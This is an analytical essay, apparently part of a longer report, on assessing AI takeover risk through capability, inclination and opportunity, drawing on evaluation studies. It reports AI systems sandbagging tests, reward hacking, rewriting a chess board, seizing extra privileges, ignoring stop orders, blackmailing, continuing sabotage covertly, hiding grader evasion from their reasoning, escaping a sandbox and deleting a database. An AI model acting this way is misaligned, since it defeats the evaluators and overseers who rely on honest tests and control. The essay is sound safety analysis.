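Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance on a test. They may rewrite the prompt, supply better tools, allow more attempts or more computing time, or train the model further on similar tasks. These choices can change the score substantially. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting the model use more computing power to work out an answer. Two teams could test the same weights and get different results because one had a larger budget. When testing for a dangerous skill,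 evaluators should try at least as hard to elicit it as anyone who might later misuse the model, or as the model itself might.

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It is a separate problem from elicitation, which deals with models that could do better with help. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. In another test, evaluators gave OpenAI's o3 questions about dangerous capabilities and warned it that doing well might lead them to remove the capability. Its written reasoning included speculation about whether the exercise was a test of alignment, and mentioned the option to "purposely degrade performance to avoid detection". The lower scores are stronger evidence of sandbagging, because a model can mention an option without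 taking it.

Success is usually better evidence than failure, since a model cannot easily break into a test server by accident. But successes can also mislead, because models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means finding a loophole that earns a high score without doing the intended task. A careless evaluator may then credit them with the wrong skill.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by running the same test with and without a warning about the consequences of the model's score. This won't catch a model that infers the consequences for itself. Bengio and colleagues report that early attempts to counter such behaviour have reduced but not eliminated it, and that penalising it can instead lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

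Assessors therefore have a reason to test deception and situational awareness early. If a model is poor at both, its low scores on other tests are fairly trustworthy. A model that is good at both may be faking a low score in hacking or AI research, so assessors should treat that score as a minimum estimate of its ability.

### From test scores to "could take over"

Someone who concludes from component scores that a system could take over is making an argument with roughly these steps:

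1. The model scores well on tests of the components.
2. It would do as well outside the tests.
3. The tests cover everything that a takeover needs.
4. The model can combine the skills, in the right order, for as long as the attempt lasts.
5. Its copies, working together, could overcome the people and systems defending against them.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before deployment often fail to predict what happens afterwards. A test task normally has a clear goal and a known scoring method, whereas a real project may have neither. But a real target may also be easier to break into than the one in the test, for example because nobody changed an old password.

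No one has a complete list of what a takeover would require. The six components, for example, don't cover keeping control after seizing it. AI systems that had taken over would still need electricity, new chips and repairs, and their time horizon on software tasks is little evidence of whether they could obtain these. But lacking a skill may not prevent a takeover, since a system that cannot repair a power station might persuade or pay people to do it.

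Using several skills together is harder than having each one. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control would require a system to use several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. A model may hack well and write persuasively, yet lose track of its plan after two days. AISI's 32-step cyber range tests whether a model can combine cyber-offence skills, but a model could finish it without persuading anyone or surviving a shutdown.

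Scores for a single copy may also understate what all the copies a company runs could do together. Copies can divide the work and share what they learn. If one copy in a hundred finds a way into a network and can share it, the rest can use it too. But a large group also creates more traffic for defenders to notice, and one copy's mistake can expose the others.

The largest gap in the argument is its treatment of defenders. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told a conference in August 2026 that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. This fairly describes a single break-in, but a takeover would probably involve a long series of actions, and a system that people detected halfway through would have to survive their response.

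In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman argued that humanity could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects security failures to do damage short of extinction, giving people chances to learn and fight back. If one AI company could no longer stop its own system, he said, another might raise the alarm and the US president could order drone strikes. Shapira replied that a billion minds running at ten times human speed could take over the world, and that he sees nobody with a stop button for all the companies.

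Much of the dispute between Korman and Christiano is about how many copies there would be and whether people would notice and act in time. Korman's plan depends on early detection and a quick decision, and Christiano expects AI systems to disrupt both. Better scores on component tests would not settle the dispute, because the two could accept the same scores and still disagree.

Missing components and strong defenders make high scores look too alarming, while sandbagging and cooperation between copies make low scores look too reassuring. An assessor has no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

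### The case for defining the class by capability

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that for some systems it won't work to observe how the system behaves and count it as dangerous only if it shows some tendency to seize control. That approach may seem better than relying on an argument with so many gaps.

Long-term planning agents are AI systems that can plan and act strategically over long periods. Some researchers argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive humans and thwart their control, because people who can interfere with its plans may prevent it from reaching its goal. Testers could find out whether a particular agent would act on this incentive by giving it a real opportunity to escape, but the test may cause the disaster it was meant to predict. They could instead give it a fake opportunity, but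 an agent capable enough to recognize the fake has good reason to behave well until the test is over, so testers couldn't infer from its good behavior that it is safe.

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen worked, asks how one can learn whether a system would try to bypass human control if it had the chance, without giving it that chance. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) also warns that testing for existential risk in real environments could do irreversible harm. The breaches of July 2026 were small examples of this danger, since the models reached real organisations during tests.

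Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should place stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. Under this proposal, capability determines which of these agents count as dangerous, however well they have behaved, because an agent would behave well whether or not it intended to seize control.

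The argument is persuasive for agents that can reliably recognise a test, but weaker for those that recognise only some tests, since several imperfect tests may still reveal something. It is also a problem for capability tests, because an agent that can hide a bad inclination may be able to hide a skill. Testers might then be unable to tell that it was "sufficiently capable" in the first place. Controls on resources avoid part of this problem, because regulators can count chips without the agent's cooperation. But resources are an increasingly rough guide to capability if much of the improvement comes after initial training.

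### Why component scores do not make a line

Identifying the AI systems that could seize control requires a threshold, and a list of the relevant capabilities does not provide one. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about which combination or level of capabilities would be enough for loss of control. They add that even with agreed thresholds, it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed them, because the capabilities may interact in ways that nobody yet understands well.

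One AI system might be an excellent hacker that writes clumsy messages, while another is highly persuasive but can barely use a command line. Neither is more capable in every respect, so they have no natural ranking. An assessor who requires a high score on every component of capability will judge both unable to seize control, and might also misjudge a system that could do so by hacking alone. If one high score is enough, the assessor will count narrow tools that could never take over on their own. Adding up the scores avoids both problems, but the assessor then has to choose weights without good evidence for them.

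Companies mostly handle this by setting separate thresholds for each kind of danger, and Stix and colleagues have criticised capability thresholds on broader grounds.

A supporter of Cohen and colleagues could answer that a boundary can be useful without being exact. Regulators could set it well below the level at which takeover seems plausible and accept that it will capture some harmless systems. This is reasonable, but it makes the size of the margin a policy choice. Capability tests can inform that choice by showing that one system is much closer to being dangerous than another. They work best on systems far from any plausible boundary. For example, a model that fails at hour-long tasks and cannot copy itself is clearly not about to take over. Assessors will disagree about systems whose scores are high but uneven.

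### Judgements between February and November 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, contains the most widely supported judgement. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". Their reasons were that agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, and that persistence had appeared only in certain laboratory settings. They added that models that showed worrying behaviour usually failed in basic ways or were detected, and that models could not sustain the combination of skills that loss of control would require.

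Some of those grounds are weaker now. METR measured Mythos Preview after the February report, the July breaches also happened after it, and Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. In the same week, AISI revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had, without prompting, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. The model combined deception with cyber offence against real targets, which is closer to what a takeover would need than a high score on either skill alone. Christiano said that AI systems made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. He worries that the same could happen in machine-learning research, which is messier and more constrained by computing power but attracts far more investment.

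None of this shows that a system can survive a determined effort to shut it down. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano himself described the harm from the Hugging Face breach and similar events as very small in scale. The February judgement may still be correct, but an assessor should no longer cite it as evidence about models released after it.

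On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. According to The Korea Times, he warned that a swarm of agents could become able to seize the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not put more time into safeguards. Tests of single copies give only indirect evidence of what a swarm could do. Control of the internet would amount to takeover only if it gave the agents lasting power over human institutions, which it might, because governments, armies and banks depend heavily on networks.

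In October, Christiano saw a real chance that within six to 18 months humanity would face AI systems that would be very hard to defeat "if they wanted to" escape or fight. In November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating. It went from 50 per cent to about two-thirds in two months, though he noted that the data deserved low confidence. He has no quantitative model behind such figures and calls any number a subjective opinion.

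Both men were forecasting what later systems might be able to do. The Korea Times found no consensus in September on how likely a catastrophe is or when one might come, and Hinton said in August that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years.

A forecast of takeover differs from a forecast of capability because it also depends on what AI systems are inclined to do and how people respond. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence at one in three. He said the risk of losing control over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

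## Measuring whether a system is inclined to seize control

A system that can take over may never try to. Evaluators can test whether a model is able to break into a server by telling it to do so, but that test doesn't show whether it would break in unasked, because the instruction supplies the motive they are looking for. They have to infer inclination from how the system works and from what it does when nobody has told it to misbehave.

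### What a system needs before it would try

Carlsmith lists conditions that an AI has to meet before it would seek power in the way that takeover scenarios describe. Four of them concern agency:

- It can plan, which means searching for ways to reach an outcome, choosing one and carrying it out.
- Planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model may be able to write a good plan on request and still produce its ordinary output in some other way.
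- It is coherent enough to see a plan through. People often fail here, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't.
- Its search for plans includes rogue options, or bids for unintended power.

Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, illustrates two reasons a search can leave out rogue options. Someone fetching a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the plan at once if she did. A sociopath without guilt may never think of robbing his elderly neighbour, but would gladly do it if the idea occurred to him. Both have clean records, but only the sociopath becomes dangerous when somebody mentions the idea. An assessor can try to tell such cases apart by presenting the rogue option to the system and watching what it does.

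The AI must also care, at least in part, about outcomes in the world, since power is mainly useful for bringing outcomes about. And it must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. An AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes might benefit from stolen computing power but have no time to steal it. This time horizon differs from METR's, which measures how long a task a model can complete. For example, a model could be able to complete a month-long task but not care about anything that happens after the task ends.

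Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions and that developers are working towards most of the others, because an assistant that can run a company has to plan, persist and aim at results. He is less sure that AI systems will have long time horizons. He sees no strong commercial argument for AI that cares about the unlimited future, though customers may want help growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for example if a model trained to be harmless learned to avoid harm in the distant future as well.

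A system that meets all six conditions still might not try to take over, because that also depends on its incentives. But a system that clearly fails one of them is unlikely to seek power as a means to some other end.

### Three things that people call intent

Suppose a company finds in its logs that a model gave itself administrator rights its task didn't require. People might say it "intended" to gain power, and they could mean several things.

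People who call an AI system "power-seeking" could mean that it has an explicit goal of gaining power, either because somebody gave it one or because it formed one itself and planned around it. They could also mean only that it tends to act in ways that give it power. *SysAdmin* uses the term in this second sense, for a model that gathers resources, avoids supervision or resists shutdown more than its task requires. A model can show this tendency while doing its best to complete the task.

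Finally, a model may do harm without seeking power. In the *SysAdmin* experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would finish a task, guess what the next one involved from its name, and start on it without instructions. An automated judge flagged some of this as power-seeking, but the researchers concluded that the model was acting on requirements it had made up. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) describe a similar case, in which a model asked to end one evaluation job also shut down others. They count this as evidence that control can fail even when a model has no coherent hidden goal.

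The difference between a model that seeks power and one that is confused matters most for predicting what the model will do next. If the company removes the administrator rights, a model with a goal of gaining power will look for another route, while a confused model will probably carry on with its work. Evaluators can test for this by removing the rights and running the task again. A confused model can still cause a loss of control, but it is unlikely to make the sustained effort that an active takeover would need.

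### Giving a model an administrator's job

*SysAdmin* is one of the more careful attempts to measure whether a model is inclined to seize control. The researchers put each model in charge of a Linux computer in an isolated test environment and gave it routine jobs, such as setting up remote login or creating a user account. Each job had a harmless solution, but extra power offered an advantage. For example, a model setting up remote login could also add its own key, which would let it back in later. The researchers measured how much access each model took beyond the minimum the job required.

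They tested seven models on 2,800 jobs in total. Each model did ten runs of ten jobs under each of four conditions, in which it received one of two warnings, the other, both or neither. The first warning was that the model would face termination if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the automatic checks. The second was that reviewers would look for shortcuts.

A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of the jobs, or 1.8 per cent. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags and rejected 11. After the researchers corrected for the judge's errors, the rates for four of the models were:

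| Model | Jobs with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. Before correction, the rate was 1 per cent (7 of 700 jobs) with the threat alone and 2 per cent (14 of 700) with no warnings. This difference is too small to show that threats improve behaviour.

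The researchers also checked that their method could detect power-seeking. When they instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and resist termination, the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge can therefore detect blatant cases, but it might still have missed a model that concealed its actions. The human reviewers read only a sample of the 2,749 jobs that the judge had passed, found nothing wrong, and assumed that the rest were harmless.

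Two details make the low rates less reassuring. Models that took 16 to 20 turns over a job showed power-seeking in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 1.0 per cent for those that finished within five turns. Invented instructions may explain part of this increase for Gemini, but a takeover would take far longer than any of these jobs, which were limited to 25 turns. Grok 4 Fast showed no power-seeking partly because it gave up early, usually after four or five turns, and it completed at most 43 per cent of the jobs in any condition. A more persistent model with the same values might have behaved worse.

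The totals also depend heavily on what the researchers counted. During some runs they sent a security alert, with the correct code, that told the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts as attempted trickery, because they arrived as user messages, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. The researchers recorded this as "resistance to goal modification" and left it out of the power-seeking score. For judging whether humans can stop a system, an ignored stop order matters more than a spare login key. But a good administrator should be suspicious of orders from an unverified source, so it would help to know whether the models still refuse when the order comes through a channel they have every reason to trust.

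A rate of 1 per cent can matter at scale, since a company that gave such a model 100,000 jobs a day would have about 1,000 incidents. But most of the incidents in *SysAdmin* were unnecessary changes to the computer's environment, and a model that changes settings without permission is very different from one that would seize control of a government.

### Scenarios written to provoke misbehaviour

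Other researchers put a model under pressure and offer it an unethical way out. In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", a model working for a fictional company learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed him.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, doubt that this study reveals much about what models would do in ordinary use. They work at AISI, which runs such tests itself. They note that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. The study also predates Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which rarely overstepped in *SysAdmin*, where a harmless solution was always available. That doesn't prove that newer models behave better, because the setting was different too.

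Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, when she first saw a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such moments as evidence of language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

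Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming. One is that it relies on anecdotes, such as the famous story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. Another fault is a lack of proper comparisons. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. They still accept the study's main finding about OpenAI's o3, because the model tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 per cent of games.

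They also argue that a menacing story can make an ordinary result seem frightening. A model told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. It might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and given information that another was better. Researchers could test this by running the same conflict with and without the menacing story.

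How much a study needs comparisons depends on its purpose, which answers part of the criticism of provoked scenarios. Evaluators need comparisons to estimate how often a model would do something. But if a company claims that its model never blackmails anyone, a single case refutes the claim, however contrived the setting. Anthropic presented its blackmail study as a stress test of this kind, not as an estimate of ordinary behaviour.

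The two sides also disagree about words such as "willing" and "pretending". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. One can reply that people deploy a particular character, the helpful assistant, and need to know what that character would do. If it sabotages a real server, the damage is real even if the model was playing a part. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning what the deceiver believes and wants others to believe.

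The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro warns of the opposite mistake, which he calls the "mimicry trap". People who have already decided that something cannot be intelligent dismiss its good performance as imitation. He is writing about intelligence, but people could dismiss evidence of a dangerous inclination in the same way.

An assessor can leave most of this dispute open, because she only needs to estimate how likely a system is to attempt a takeover. But she can't ignore the complaint about missing comparisons, because a collection of striking transcripts doesn't show how often a model misbehaves.

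### Sabotage that has already begun

Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that Claude Mythos Preview did not go rogue when AISI gave it a fresh task. AISI also ran "continuation" tests, in which the prompt contains earlier reasoning and actions that are already partway to sabotage. In these tests, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors, and in most of those cases it did so covertly.

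One possible explanation is that language models are good at continuing whatever text they receive, so a more capable model may simply be better at staying in character. This would make the result less sinister but not much less dangerous, because an agent on a long job constantly reads its own earlier output, and one bad step could lead to others. Verma and Tkeshelashvili add that an attacker could plant text that starts the sabotage, or a user could include such text by accident.

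Tests on fresh tasks measure only how often a model starts to misbehave. An assessor also needs to know how often someone or something else might start the misbehavior, and how likely the model is to continue it. A model that never starts sabotage on its own but usually continues it could be safe in a closed laboratory and dangerous in a job that involves reading strangers' emails.

### Tests that a model can recognise

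A model is evaluation-aware if it recognises that it is in a test. Some of the evidence that models are evaluation-aware is weaker than it seems. In one study, models identified with high accuracy which of the transcripts they were shown came from tests. Summerfield and colleagues object that this shows only that models can classify transcripts, not that they recognise when they are being tested themselves.

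Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview are harder to dismiss. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. This happened more often in scenarios about shutdown and high autonomy, which matter most for loss of control. The figure doesn't show that the model behaved better in those transcripts than it otherwise would have. But in one training episode, the model worked out how to avoid detection by the grader and left this out of its written reasoning. *SysAdmin* looked for evaluation awareness by reading the models' written thoughts, which would have missed such a case.

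Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if an inclined model would probably recognise the test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is inclined to seize control, and that an inclined model would pass every test it recognises and fail every other, while a harmless model would always pass. If an inclined model would recognise 20 per cent of tests, one pass lowers the assessor's estimate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If it would recognise 90 per cent, the estimate falls only to about 9 per cent.

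Twenty clean results would bring the estimate down to about 1 per cent even in the second case, provided the tests were independent. They rarely are, because a model that recognises one fake office as a test will probably recognise others built the same way. As Cohen and colleagues warned, clean results are also weakest as evidence about the most capable agents, which are likely to be best at recognising tests.

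Awareness of being tested can also distort bad results. A model that treats a scenario as fiction might blackmail a made-up employee because that seems to fit the story, but never blackmail a real one.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or they can watch what the model does in real work. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's alignment before allowing wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while that use was being monitored. Earlier versions had escaped from a restricted environment and publicised how they did it. Anthropic says that the final version is greatly improved but that reckless and deceptive behaviour is not completely absent. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on testing before deployment and more on gradual release and continuous monitoring. This is sensible, although monitoring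 finds a dangerous inclination only after the model has an opportunity to act on it.

### What theory predicts

If tests barely change an assessor's estimate, her final estimate depends largely on her starting one. People who start with a high estimate often appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides instrumental convergence into three claims. The weakest is that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The strongest, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument that AI systems would take over needs the strongest claim, which the other two don't establish. For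 example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical argument in 2021. In their model an agent moves between states, and each state gives it a reward. They define the agent's power in a state s as

> Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

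Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. V\* is the total reward the agent can collect from s if it acts as well as possible, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

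Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer under most rearrangements of the rewards, and that keeping options open therefore tends to be the best choice. Shutdown leaves only one option. Suppose an agent must choose one of four states to stay in for good, and one of them is shutdown. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent would avoid it in the other 18.

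Thorstad raises three objections. First, avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. Second, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it. Third, power in their sense just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that to save the whales.

His second objection is that if the theorem applied to real agents, there would be an easy fix. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has the most options, so by the same theorem most agents would go there. If a sophisticated agent would recognize Dreamland as shutdown under another name, then counting states is a poor way to predict what such agents do.

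The third objection seems the most important. The theorem is about most rearrangements of an agent's rewards, but training does not pick a rearrangement at random. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and his decent values are not a matter of luck just because he could do many worse things to her. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the same point with a comparison from Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. The essay adds that whether developers can select an AI's motives precisely enough is an open empirical question.

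Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models already understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify the right answer, but not that the answer would guide its actions. Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

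Training has also produced the wrong goal in real systems. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that earned points in a boat-racing game by steering in circles instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to collect shields as protection from monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but replies that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that none involves a goal close to one that would disempower humans.

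Bales and colleagues think both sides should pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have. If developers will only ever build systems with a narrow range of goals, it doesn't matter much whether power helps with most possible goals. This also weakens some of the sceptics' results, which assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks that it may not predict much, partly because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

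Turner and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't justify a high starting estimate. Thorstad's objections don't justify a very low one, because refuting an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. A reasonable estimate has to depend on how developers trained the particular system and what it has done since.

### Whether inclination should define the class

The case for defining the dangerous class by inclination is that a very capable system with no goals of its own would not try to take over, so it isn't a threat in the way that a capable agent might be. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that it is possible and desirable to build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Carlsmith also thinks people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from AI systems that don't meet his conditions, for example because they plan only over short periods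 or know little about their own situation.

A definition based on capability alone might count a system that answers difficult chemistry questions and then stops as dangerous if it was skilled enough. A definition based on inclination would exclude it, which would give developers a reason to build such systems instead of agents. A person could still misuse the answers, but that is a different problem from an AI system seizing control.

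However, people tend to add goals to systems that lack them, because goals are useful. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT internet access and other abilities to turn it into an assistant that could pursue goals. Someone could do the same with the chemistry system, so any exemption should apply to the complete system and not to its weights. Carlsmith adds that a model might develop the traits of an agent even when its developers trained it only to predict text.

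A system's inclination also changes easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro sought power in about one job in 18 under ordinary instructions, and in every run when instructed to. Training can change a model's behaviour too, but Summerfield and colleagues note that safety training may be superficial or easy to reverse. A finding about a system's inclination therefore applies only to the prompts, tools and version that the evaluators tested.

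Even if a system really is less inclined to seize control, it may not be safer. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili dislike the comparison because people can choose not to go climbing but may have no choice about depending on AI. But they agree that a more capable model can do more harm when it fails.

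These problems are less serious for a system that lacks the prerequisites than for an agent that has them but has behaved well so far. Inspectors can check whether the chemistry system keeps memory between questions, runs in a loop or has tools to act with. If it has none of these, it has little means of carrying out a long plan, whatever it might prefer. For an agent that can plan for months, inspectors have to rely on its record, including its behaviour in tests it may have recognised as tests.

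## Assessing the opportunity a system has been given

Opportunity is easier to check than inclination. To check whether an AI agent can change a company's code or spend its money, an assessor can read the settings of its accounts and ask the people who manage them. She doesn't have to get the agent to try its best, or wonder how it would behave if it thought nobody was watching.

### Why start with access

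Stix and colleagues base their framework in *The Loss of Control Playbook* on this advantage. They would ideally start from capabilities and propensities, but they don't think policymakers could apply such a framework yet, because researchers disagree about too much of it. There are no agreed thresholds and no agreed list of the capabilities that loss of control requires, and researchers dispute even the items that appear on most lists. For example, many lists include the ability to survive and spread without human help, but researchers disagree about whether a system would have to copy itself for this to end in loss of control. The categories also keep changing. Researchers at Google DeepMind grouped deceptive alignment with other deception and persuasion risks in 2024, then treated it as a separate area in 2025.

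An administrator can list and restrict a system's accounts without first assessing its capability or intent. If a company cuts off an agent's access to its payment system, it limits the damage the agent could do, whatever the agent's abilities or inclinations. This works as long as the company's settings really determine what the agent can reach.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

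Stix and colleagues divide a system's surroundings into three parts. One is the deployment context, which is the environment a system works in and the job it does there. A model that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the same army select targets share an environment, but a failure of the second could kill people.

Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could reasonably be expected to do severe damage, and if complexity or lack of time makes the damage likely to spread before anyone can stop it. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. These contexts differ from others in their criticality, or how much depends on the system working properly, and not necessarily in how often malfunctions occur. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the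 benefits.

Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as an internet connection, a mail server or the ability to run code. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. One agent may be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts, while another may have permission to publish posts but no connection to the site. An assessor should record both affordances and permissions, because the second agent could publish once connected, and the person who connects it may not know that it already has permission.

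Together, the three parts largely overlap with what Bengio and colleagues call the "deployment environment", and all three are relevant to a system's specific ability.

### How far a failure could spread

An assessor also needs to know how bad a failure could get. Stix and colleagues offer a rough scale with three grades of loss of control (deviation, bounded and strict). To build it, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They could estimate the economic damage for only 12, because the rest lacked detail, and they used that estimate as a stand-in for both severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

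They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, which is the $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. Strict loss of control begins around human extinction, which they price at about $544 trillion. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and the other four were strict.

Deviations have already happened. One coding system deleted a company's production database after being told not to change anything. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control is much worse. In one fictional scenario, an AI system that protects American computer networks begins to treat human delays as a security risk and locks the administrators out. Hospitals and ports slow drastically before people take the affected systems offline.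 Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at $13.3 trillion, the midpoint of a range from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion that they calculated by imagining that two past hurricanes had struck the whole country.

These estimates are very rough, and a high cost doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost control. One of the "bounded" scenarios is an email assistant that gradually makes people more anxious and easier to offend. Stix and colleagues assume that it gives an anxiety disorder to an extra 1 per cent of American adults, and estimate the medical costs at $6.3 billion a year. That puts it above the line, although people could presumably have switched the assistant off once they noticed the problem. They also gave each scenario the same figure for severity and persistence, so their graph doesn't show the difference between an expensive disaster that people stop quickly and a less expensive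 one that they can't stop at all. They suggest such cases as a topic for future research.

The scale has a more serious gap for assessing takeover, because Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study. They consider it too uncertain, and their main example of strict loss of control is extinction. But AI systems could permanently take power from human governments while keeping everyone alive and the economy growing. Such a takeover might cost very little in dollars. An assessor can use the grades to record how much damage a failure might do, but should separately record whether people could take back control.

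### An inventory for a coding agent

Stix and colleagues provide a checklist for recording what a system has access to, and apply it to an AI assistant that manages someone's email. They conclude that the assistant doesn't need general internet access, because the user can supply the necessary information, and that it doesn't need permission to delete emails, because archiving them clears the inbox just as well. They also notice that an assistant with access to the user's files could attach any of them to an email, including confidential ones. Finding unintended uses like this is especially useful, because the person who granted the access was probably thinking only of its intended use.

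The same method works for a larger system. In an invented example, a company sells scheduling software to 300 hospitals and uses an AI agent to fix bugs. For each kind of access the agent has, the assessor writes down what the agent can do with it, whether the job requires it, and what a failure would affect.

| Access | What the agent can do | Does the job require it? | What a failure could affect |
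|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | read the company's code and propose changes | yes, for the product it works on | other products that share the code |
| Test server | run programs | yes | very little, if the server holds no real data and has no outside connections |
| Release system | install new versions for customers | no, if staff can release the fixes | all 300 hospitals, within minutes |
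| Cloud account | rent more computers | rarely | the company's bills, and machines that its staff may not know about |
| Staff chat | ask for help, information or more access | no, but it is useful | anything that the people it can message are able to give it |

Access to the release system matters most. The agent works for a software company, where a person would otherwise decide which of its changes reach customers. With this access, the agent can write a change and install it in 300 hospitals, so it effectively works in critical infrastructure. Assessors using Stix and colleagues' checklist consider whether a particular affordance or permission would make the context high-stakes.

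A failure would cross the $1.4 billion line only if it cost the hospitals an average of about $4.7 million each. That seems unlikely if the company can restore the old version within an hour. It is more plausible if the new version corrupts appointment records for weeks before anybody notices. The assessor therefore needs to know how long recovery would take. She can't learn this from a list of accounts, but one way to find out is to have the company practise restoring the old version.

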